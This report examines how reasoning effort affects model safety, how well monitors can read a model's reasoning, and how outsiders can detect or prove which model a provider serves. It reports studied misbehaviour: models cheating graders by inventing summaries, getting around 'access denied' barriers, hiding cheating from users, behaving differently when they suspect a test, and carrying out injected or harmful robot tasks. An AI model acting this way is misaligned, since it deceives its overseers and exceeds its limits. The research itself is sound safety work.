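Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful purpose. Confused answers therefore counted as safe, which should have made the low setting look safer, so the result is more convincing than it would be under a looser definition. However, they didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests at each effort level. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of those too, so part of the improvement at higher effort may come from general caution. The low-effort figures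 for the larger model also contain an error. The paper gives scores of 72% with no added text and 12% with the most, but an average of 27% across three lengths, which is too low even if the third score was zero.

Reasoning effort mattered much less in a test of prompt injection. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used a model trained to write such attacks against GPT-5.6 Terra. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4% and 43.6%. On tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, high effort did no better than low.

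More reasoning can also make a model's behaviour worse. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that its measure of alignment failures in Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% at a reasoning length of 4,096. In the larger Qwen3-14B, it rose from 3.1% to 5.4%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies cheating, which it defines as scoring well in a way that nobody intended. In one of its eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The model cheats if it invents a summary instead of reporting the problem, exploiting a grader that checks only the format. All six models with adjustable reasoning cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

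However, the two Claude models in the study cheated most, or tied for most, with reasoning turned off. A provider might therefore reduce cheating by lowering effort slightly but increase it by removing reasoning entirely. Most of the models in the study date from 2025, but OpenAI suspects that high effort contributes to similar problems in a newer one. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI partly attributes Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions to its persistence at the highest effort levels, which OpenAI's staff use widely.

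The most recent model tested this way is GPT-6 Astra. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, had it control a robot arm, mostly in simulation. Some tasks were openly harmful, some contained injected instructions, and others looked harmless but were not, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth was wet. Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 26 of 36 tasks at low effort and 33 of 35 at high effort.

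Astra never refused a task or asked for confirmation at any setting. It caused less harm at low effort because it failed at more of the tasks. A model that fails at harmful tasks through lack of skill will probably fail at useful ones too. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

| Test | Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out a scattered harmful request, 64,000 tokens (Fu and colleagues) | GPT-oss-120b | 88% | 60% | 37% |
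| Carries out a scattered harmful request, 16,000 tokens (Fu and colleagues) | GPT-oss-20b | 93% | 40% | 24% |
| Obeys an injected instruction, one attempt (*Climbing the Hill*) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| Reaches an unsafe outcome with a robot arm (Sun and Zhang) | GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 75% | 94% |

Lower numbers are better in every row. Both the models and the tests differ between rows, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from each. But the results rule out a simple rule that more reasoning always makes a model safer, or always makes it less safe.

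### What system cards report by effort level

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI promises to show "a curve across different levels of effort" rather than a single score. It does this mainly for capabilities. For example, one chart shows how the model's success at turning known software flaws into working attacks changes with the number of tokens it writes. Most safety scores are single numbers with no effort level given.

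| Result in the GPT-5.6 card | How OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | By number of tokens written |
| Disallowed content | One score per model, no effort level |
| Resistance to prompt injection | One score per model, no effort level |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | One score per model, no effort level |
| Avoiding damage to users' data | One score per model, no effort level |
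| How well a monitor can detect misbehaviour | By length of reasoning, with a breakdown at medium effort |
| Ability to control its own reasoning text | By length of reasoning |
| Reasoning about how it will be graded | One effort level for most tests, a realistic mix for simulated use |

Sol resisted 91.0% of one kind of injection, but readers can't tell whether it was running at low or maximum effort. If OpenAI later reduced Sol's reasoning, outsiders couldn't look up how that changed the score. The simulated use is closer to what customers get because OpenAI resamples real conversations at the mix of effort levels people use, but that mix would go out of date if OpenAI changed the default effort level.

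OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more explicit about effort, but it reports several of its main alignment results at the maximum setting. One test measured how often a model tried to get around a barrier it should have respected, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Testing at maximum effort makes sense if high effort makes models more persistent, but these results don't show how either model behaves at the lower settings that save the provider money.

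Testing at maximum effort may also make a model more likely to suspect a test, and a model that suspects one may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. But longer reasoning also gives a model more room to mention a suspicion it might have had anyway.

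Outside evaluators also sometimes leave out the effort setting. The evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR doesn't state the effort level in its summary, although the experiments on cheating suggest that effort could affect the result.

### Lower defaults, smaller budgets and lost reasoning

Providers can reduce a model's reasoning in several ways that affect safety differently, though users tend to describe any such loss as the model "thinking less".

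A provider can lower the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. Users can reverse this if they know about it, and researchers can test the old and new settings side by side. But most people keep the default, so its safety matters more than that of the best available setting.

A provider could instead reduce how much a model reasons at a given setting without renaming the setting, as users suspected of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. A safety test run at "high" before the change would then no longer describe what users get when they select "high". Confirming such a change would require a trustworthy count of the hidden reasoning tokens. The same setting name can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. According to OpenAI, Astra writes substantially shorter reasoning at medium effort than Sol does, so a customer who switches from Sol to Astra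 and stays at medium gets less reasoning.

With Claude Code's caching bug, the model could still reason at length on each turn, but the program deleted its earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent reads a web page and works out that part of the text is an attacker's instruction. On the next turn the page is still in the conversation but the agent's conclusion is gone, so it has to spot the attack again. If it did so 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, it would succeed on all of ten turns only about 60% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so this exaggerates the danger. The experiments described above can't be used to estimate the harm from this bug, because they varied how much a model reasons and didn't test the loss of earlier reasoning.

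### Less text for a monitor to read

Developers also use a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A second model, the monitor, reads it for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. These signs sometimes appear only in the reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, in its reasoning Sol often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out in its message to the user.

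Shorter reasoning gives the monitor less evidence. OpenAI measured this on tasks where it already knew whether the model had misbehaved or had relied on a hint. Its score combined the share of cases the monitor caught when the model had done either with the share it cleared when the model had done neither. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score generally rose as the reasoning got longer.

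Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than Sol was. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which omitted or weakened the evidence and was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap was especially large at medium effort. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from the two models, the gap mostly closed in several tests but remained in others, including one on whether the model would destroy a user's work, so length explains only part of the difference.

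Evidence from smaller models is mixed. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested eight methods of changing how Qwen3-4B reasons, four of them meant to save tokens. Methods that produced longer output also tended to make the model easier to monitor and harder to mislead with false hints. The correlation between output length and resistance to hints was 0.73, but with only eight methods, the true correlation could easily be much weaker.

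*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used three methods to train models to reason more briefly. The shorter reasoning was mostly less faithful to how the models reached their answers, but it was usually about as useful to a monitor as before. Where monitoring got worse, the decline depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. A model trained to be concise may therefore be only slightly harder to monitor, but a provider has more reason to recheck its monitors after greatly shortening an existing model's reasoning.

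Monitors can still examine a model's actions, and OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads both its actions and its reasoning. Actions are often enough to reveal something as blatant as deleting files, but they are much less useful for telling whether a model did poor work on purpose or by mistake.

Newer models also need less written reasoning to do the same work. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes without writing any reasoning, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The institute's results suggest that Astra's figure may be about ten times higher than Sol's. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with reasoning turned off. It is concerned because a model that can do more without written reasoning can also misbehave in more complex ways without leaving a monitor anything to read.

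## Can outsiders detect a downgrade from the model's answers?

Outsiders can often detect that a model has changed, and the cheapest tests cost less than a dollar a year to run. But they need something to compare the answers with, and they usually can't tell which part of the system changed or whether users are worse off. Tests that compare whole answers tend to miss the subtlest cost-cutting changes, such as rounding the model's numbers to 8 bits or sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model.

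### Why rerunning a benchmark is a weak test

The obvious way to check a model is to run a benchmark now and again later. Suppose its true accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of catching the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of questions needed in each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500.

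The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the power, and the second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a 1-point fall would take about four times as many questions as detecting a 2-point fall. Asking the same questions both times reduces the number needed. If 6% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, about 2,000 questions would be enough.

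Quantization often lowers a model's benchmark scores by less than 2 points. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with their own 8-bit copies on four benchmarks and found most pairs nearly indistinguishable. Llama-3-70B went from 78.2% to 77.8% on a general knowledge test and from 88.4% to 87.5% on school mathematics. On a set of hard science questions, its 8-bit copy did better than the original, scoring 33.2% against 29.6%. The clearest exception was the small Llama-3-8B, which fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on competition mathematics, so a benchmark can sometimes detect the loss.

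Frequent benchmarking is also expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. DailyBench cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Other simple checks do no better against quantization. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the answers gave at most the model's family and developer, and a line in the system prompt could often make a model claim to be a different one. They also trained classifiers to tell a quantized model's writing from the original's. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier research. Checking for identical answers didn't work either, because even at temperature zero, the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from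 a local copy over 100 prompts.

### Comparing many answers with a trusted copy

A better test examines the distribution of a model's answers, regardless of whether they are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a practical version. The auditor picks 25 snippets of Wikipedia as prompts and collects about ten continuations of each from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model.

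The auditor then takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. The average count is A when both continuations come from the trusted copy, B when both come from the API, and C when one comes from each. The distance between the two systems is A + B − 2C. If both are the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance about zero. If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 10, the distance is 6.

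Chance alone can produce some distance. To find out how much, the auditor can split all the answers randomly into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the systems differ.

In simulations with quantized models and models whose text carried a hidden watermark, the test had a median power of 77.4% at ten answers per prompt. It was much weaker when Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as auditors usually must because many APIs return only text. With characters, it detected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B every time but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

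Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024. An endpoint here is one model as served by one company, and these came from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. To be fair to the companies, the test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. It flagged 11 of the 31, including all four run by Perplexity. Perplexity's Llama-3-8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the original's, which could come from different sampling settings as well as from different weights. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

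*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The auditor then finds where each token in the 101 answers ranks in the local copy's list of likely next tokens, and scores each answer by averaging the logarithms of these ranks. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land in any position when the 101 answers are sorted by score. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the API's answers should therefore land in each tenth of the order. The auditor uses a standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) to check whether chance could explain any bunching.

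Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's statistical power as the share of substituted answers rose from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit copies of three models, the rank-based test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and the equality test between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. The rank-based test uses ordinary prompts from real conversations, which are harder for a provider to recognise as a test.

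It also avoided a false alarm on a live service. The equality test always flagged the Mistral-7B model served by Hugging Face, because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the equality test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Unknown settings are a bigger problem. Honest providers use different temperatures, add penalties for repetition and insert their own system prompts, mostly without documenting it. *API-TAIL* recalibrated the equality and rank-based tests to tolerate a range of such settings. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test could detect a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to another model. The paper proposes a competing test, so it may not have used the best versions of the older ones. But settings do vary in practice, since one model's own developer applied a repetition-type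 penalty on its official endpoint.

*API-TAIL* handles this by assuming that a legitimate setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model makes individual answers look odd. It measures each answer's surprisal (how improbable it is under the claimed model), finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It never caught the substitution in one of the other three, where an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced the newer one. It treats 8-bit weights as a legitimate setting, so it isn't meant to detect 8-bit quantization.

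### Watching a single token

Continuous monitoring has to be much cheaper. One way is to send the same tiny request repeatedly and compare the results with the endpoint's earlier ones.

Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities along with the text. These log-probabilities carry far more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "the" drops from 31% to 29%, an auditor who sees only the chosen tokens would need thousands of requests to notice.

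Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. Each response lists possible tokens with their log-probabilities, which vary slightly from request to request, so they repeat the request several times in each of two periods. For each listed token, they average the log-probabilities within each period and take the gap between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these gaps. They then shuffle the requests between the two periods to see how large this mean could be by chance.

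The experiment compared the method with two alternatives on five small models, each altered in 58 ways. The score below is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks for a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
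| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. So the 37 changes are unconfirmed, although the threshold for flagging a change was strict, at 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

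The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that returned none in March 2025.

### Why near-ties are so sensitive

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, B3IT, that gets much of the same sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probability.

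Suppose a model's internal scores for its two leading tokens differ by g, and all other tokens score far lower. At temperature T, the software picks the first token with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). If the two tokens tie, g is 0 and the software picks each half the time. Suppose a small change to the model then raises g to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 51.2%, and an auditor would need more than 10,000 requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 99.3%, and a few requests are enough. If the first token had already been 5 points ahead, the software would have picked it practically every time both before and after the change, and the auditor would not have detected the change.

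In this two-token case, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p(1 − p)/T². If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 as the temperature T falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero.

Exact ties between a model's most likely next tokens should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and batching make many prompts give different answers even at temperature zero. This noise makes those prompts easy to find, though it also makes checking for identical answers unreliable.

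The auditor sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then chooses five of these prompts and records 50 answers to each as a baseline. Each later check collects three answers per prompt. If the model has changed, most of the prompts will probably now produce a single answer. A prompt that still produces two answers equally often will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, but all five would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

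On nine small models with known changes, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

To test how widely the method applies, Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on up to 78% with more effort. To measure how often models change, they watched a separate group of 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a newer 14-billion-parameter model.

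All 131 endpoints were cheap, because the researchers left out any that charged more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. B3IT would also be hard to use on the most expensive models, because it requires a very low temperature and access to the first token the model writes. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures, and OpenAI hides the text of its reasoning. The method failed on two gpt-oss endpoints at Amazon because the API didn't return the reasoning.

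### Catching a provider that diverts only some requests

A provider can make a downgrade harder to detect by serving the real model most of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original model, the equality test did no better than chance.

The July 2026 paper *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calculates how many queries an auditor needs. Suppose the provider substitutes a share ε of its traffic, and each substituted answer has a chance q of giving itself away. One query then exposes the provider with probability εq, and m independent queries all miss with probability (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). If the auditor accepts a chance δ of missing the substitution, the number of queries needed is

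m = ln(1/δ)/(εq).

With ε = 0.1, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3.0/0.03, or about 100 queries.

The formula works only if honest answers almost never look suspicious. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% over 100 queries, at most one honest answer in 2,000 can trigger the alarm. If 5% of honest answers look suspicious instead, diverting a tenth of the traffic raises the suspicious share only from 5% to 7.5%. The auditor then needs about 1,000 queries to tell these rates apart with the same 5% risk of a false alarm and of a missed downgrade. The number of queries in this harder case grows with 1/ε², so halving the diverted share quadruples it, rather than doubling it as in the easy case.

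The paper's own test, IRIS, prompts a model for random digits or strings, much like the web page that Chinese users tried on GPT-6 Astra. A classifier learns the patterns in each known model's answers, then scores the answers of the model being checked. IRIS was tested in simulations built from the real answers of 17 commercial models. When 30% of requests were diverted to another model, it detected the diversion 85% of the time with 80 queries, and its false alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures cover the 218 pairs of models that were different enough to test. The other 54 pairs were too similar, and many of them were closely related models. This matters because a provider's cheapest substitute is often a smaller model from the same family.

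The formula also shows why rare faults are hard to detect. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if 30% of the affected answers had been recognisably faulty, an auditor would have needed about 1,250 independent queries to be 95% sure of seeing one. Those queries would have needed to come from many separate conversations, because follow-up requests in a conversation were likely to go to the same server.

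### What an outsider can compare a closed model with

The equality test, the rank-based test and *API-TAIL* work best with open models, because anyone can run a trusted copy. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the developer's service is the only authentic source, so an outsider can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues note that stored answers can serve as the reference.

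Comparing a model's current answers with its earlier ones can't reveal a downgrade made before launch. If a developer tested a model at 16-bit precision and launched it at 8-bit, every later check would find it stable. Auditors also have to record answers before a closed model changes, because afterward nobody outside the company can ask the old version new questions.

Companies that resell closed models are easier to check, because their answers can be compared with those from the developer's official API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both the reseller and the official API to make five simple choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour, and repeat each question 50 times. They compare how often each option comes up and combine the five results into a single p-value. In tests on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude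 Sonnet 5.5, this usually caught a complete swap. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample wasn't random.

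The table compares the methods. Yearly costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the API must provide | Trusted reference copy needed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 benchmark questions | Text | No, earlier scores are enough | $332 a year |
| Model equality test (Gao and colleagues) | Text | Yes, or stored answers from the same API | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year |
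| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text | Yes, with the model's weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers |
| *API-TAIL* | Text | Yes, with the model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes on a GPU |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities | No | $0.14 a year |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | Text at a very low temperature | No | $2.20 a year |
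| IRIS (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*) | Text | Yes, but a trusted API is enough | 80 requests in the main trial |
| Simple choices (Miao and colleagues) | Text | Yes, but a trusted API is enough | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

### A detected change is not a detected harm

All of these tests except the benchmark detect only whether the answers are different, and different answers can be just as good. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on programming problems, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some systems gave very different answers but were equally bad, because there are many ways to get a program wrong.

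*Ventor-QTest* found an even weaker link on one benchmark. It measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from a trusted reference, both on average and in their worst runs. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on hard science questions. But large occasional departures went along with lower pass rates on Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks that expose the agent to more of the model's output. This pattern makes sense because an intermittent fault has more chances to do damage during a long task, but seven versions are too few to establish it.

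Harmless engineering work can also raise alarms, because the most sensitive tests react to a new chip or a faster kernel as readily as to quantization. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate the causes, and argue that providers should disclose any systematic change because it can affect research and applications. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, but an alarm that could have any of these causes is poor evidence of a downgrade. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, so a customer who treated every such difference as fraud would rule out almost every provider. Its paper attributes the results to real differences in quantization and kernels.

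Miao and colleagues found that small changes to a model's settings could trigger a rejection even though the model was the same. Wu and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't identify the model behind an answer or prove a breach of contract. When they repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven gained or lost a flag. Some resellers may have changed what they served, and other results may have been borderline.

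Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Monitors therefore need much stricter thresholds, or a rule that a change must last several days, as in the B3IT trial.

Monitoring that needs few queries is most useful as a trigger for a larger test. An auditor who cares about safety could store a closed model's answers to several thousand harmful and harmless requests soon after launch, check a single token every hour, and repeat the full set only when that check raises an alarm. The full set is still necessary because the hourly check doesn't measure refusals. Many individual answers can change while the overall rate of harmful ones hardly moves, as happened with Kaya's 8-bit copies.

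### Downgrades that these tests miss

The biggest gap in these tests is detecting cuts to reasoning. A test that looks only at the first token can miss a change that makes the model stop earlier. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such changes rare. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* leaves out reasoning effort because a reseller that bills by the token gains nothing by shortening the reasoning. That argument doesn't apply to flat-rate subscriptions. However, these tests are built for APIs, and subscribers mostly use chatbots and programming tools such as Claude Code.

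Providers can also withhold the information a test needs, and some restrict testing in their contract terms. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 when customers reached it through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring more expensive. They don't claim that OpenAI did this to prevent monitoring.

A provider that recognises an audit can treat it differently from ordinary traffic. Published benchmarks are the easiest tests to recognise, but unusual or repetitive requests can also stand out. *Ventor-QTest* points out that keeping the questions secret only delays recognition, since a provider sees every question when it arrives. Researchers have shown that a weaker model can learn to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Tests built from ordinary user prompts are harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues built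 one, but they haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

A provider that treats test requests differently can create inconsistencies that another test detects, and Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught cheating on an audit would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Still, a clean result from any of these tests shows only that the provider answered the test requests as expected. Outsiders would need evidence from the provider's own machines, such as hardware attestation, to learn which model it runs the rest of the time.

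## Can a provider prove which model it is running?

A provider can at least partly prove which model it is running. With secure hardware, it can prove which weights and software a machine has loaded, and the machine loses only a few percent of its speed. It can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights, but this still takes dozens of times as much computation as producing the answer. Neither method covers the system prompt, the router or the filters unless the provider includes them.

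| Evidence | What it shows | Who can check it | Extra cost | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name returned with the answer | What the provider claims to run | Nobody | Almost none | The provider |
| Hash of the deployed files | Exactly which files the provider claims to run | Nobody outside the company | Almost none | The provider |
| Rerunning a sample of answers | The answers fit the model, allowing for rounding | Anyone with the weights | One cheap rerun per sampled answer | Whoever does the rerun |
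| Secure hardware | Which software and weights the machine loaded | Any user | 3% to 15% of throughput in one test | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer fits the model the provider committed to | Any user | Dozens of times the computation | The mathematics and the checking program |

### Names and hashes

Most APIs return the model's name with each answer. Some have also returned a fingerprint, a short code that changes when the provider changes its setup. Both help customers follow an honest provider's changes, such as pointing an alias at a new snapshot. But the provider supplies both, and Abraham and Bucknall note that outsiders have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters match the name. A reseller that secretly uses GPT-6 Luna can return the name GPT-6 Sol. A provider can also sign a false name, although the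 signed statement could be useful in a lawsuit.

A content hash identifies a model's files exactly. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single bit produces a completely different code, so a quantized copy of a model has a different hash from the original. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by its hash and lets customers keep calling old versions. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found between a tested model and a served one. They write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the two are identical, which slightly overstates it, because customers still have to trust Replicate to run those files.

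### Rerunning a sample of answers

Anyone who has the weights can check an answer by running the model on it again. This is faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has every token and can process them all in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a pass has three to five times the throughput of normal generation. But rounding and batching make even an honest provider's answers vary, so the checker can't require an exact match.

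Their main method removes most of this variation by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. To choose a token, the software adds random noise to each candidate's internal score and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" 4.6, and the seed gives them noise of 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so an honest provider should return "dog". If it returns "cat", the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can explain an occasional small gap, but not many large ones.

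In tests on three open models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps let Karvonen and colleagues detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They report that the method also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test of answers alone could not do reliably.

A provider can make checking faster by also sending a compact record of the model's internal state. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed one called TOPLOC, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. They reported no false alarms and no misses when they changed the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold missed changes as small as quantization, but that a separate classifier trained on its measurements could detect 4-bit weights. Using their own record,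 they detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

These records show that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the real model over it once to produce the record. This could still save the provider money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would use up the computation the provider was trying to save. By their own figures, processing a finished text costs a fifth to a third as much as writing it, so if the cheaper model cost 5% as much as the real one, the provider would save roughly 62% to 75%. A shared seed exposes the substitution, because the cheaper model's words would often differ from those the real model would have chosen with that seed.

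The checker also has to decide how much variation to allow. For one of the three models, an honest setup of a common inference program differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did.

Outsiders can use this method only on open models. They can already do so at temperature zero, where no shared seed is needed. But a dishonest host could serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the check itself or give an auditor the weights. Developers have a reason to run it, because it can also catch accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top few candidates, somewhat like Anthropic's token-selection bug of 2025. Their method detected it quickly in a Llama model but had more trouble with a larger Qwen model.

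### Secure hardware

Some processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it while it runs. They can also sign a statement identifying the program, using a key that the chip maker built in. This signed statement, called a hardware attestation, lets a user check what a remote machine is running.

Cai and colleagues measured how much secure mode slows one Nvidia H100 chip running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With 64 requests at a time, secure mode cut throughput by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it cut throughput by 15.4%. Users waited 9% to 16% longer for the first token. Commercial providers keep their chips busy, so the smaller loss is closer to what they would face. However, the largest models run on many chips, and encrypting the traffic between chips could slow them further.

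The steps below show how one attested request could work. They follow Cai and colleagues' design, but add a hash of the configuration and a signature on each answer.

1. An evaluator tests the model before release. The developer hashes the weights and a configuration file, which lists the precision, system prompt, filters and default reasoning effort. The evaluation report prints both hashes. Suppose the hash of the weights begins with 7f3a.
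2. The provider starts a secure virtual machine. The processor measures (hashes) the core of the operating system and its startup files, and a startup program checks the disk, so nobody can swap in different software.
3. The inference program loads the weights and the configuration file and hashes both. It also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the secure machine.
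4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement of the software and the program's public key.
5. A user sends a question with a random number attached. The program signs the question, the number, the answer and the two hashes, and returns them with the processor's report.
6. The user's software verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the published source code. It then compares the two hashes with those in the evaluation report. If the provider had loaded a 4-bit copy, the first hash would not begin with 7f3a. The random number stops the provider from replaying an old answer.

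The machine hashes the model only when loading it, so hashing doesn't slow down each answer. At 2 GB per second, hashing a 140 GB model would take 70 seconds.

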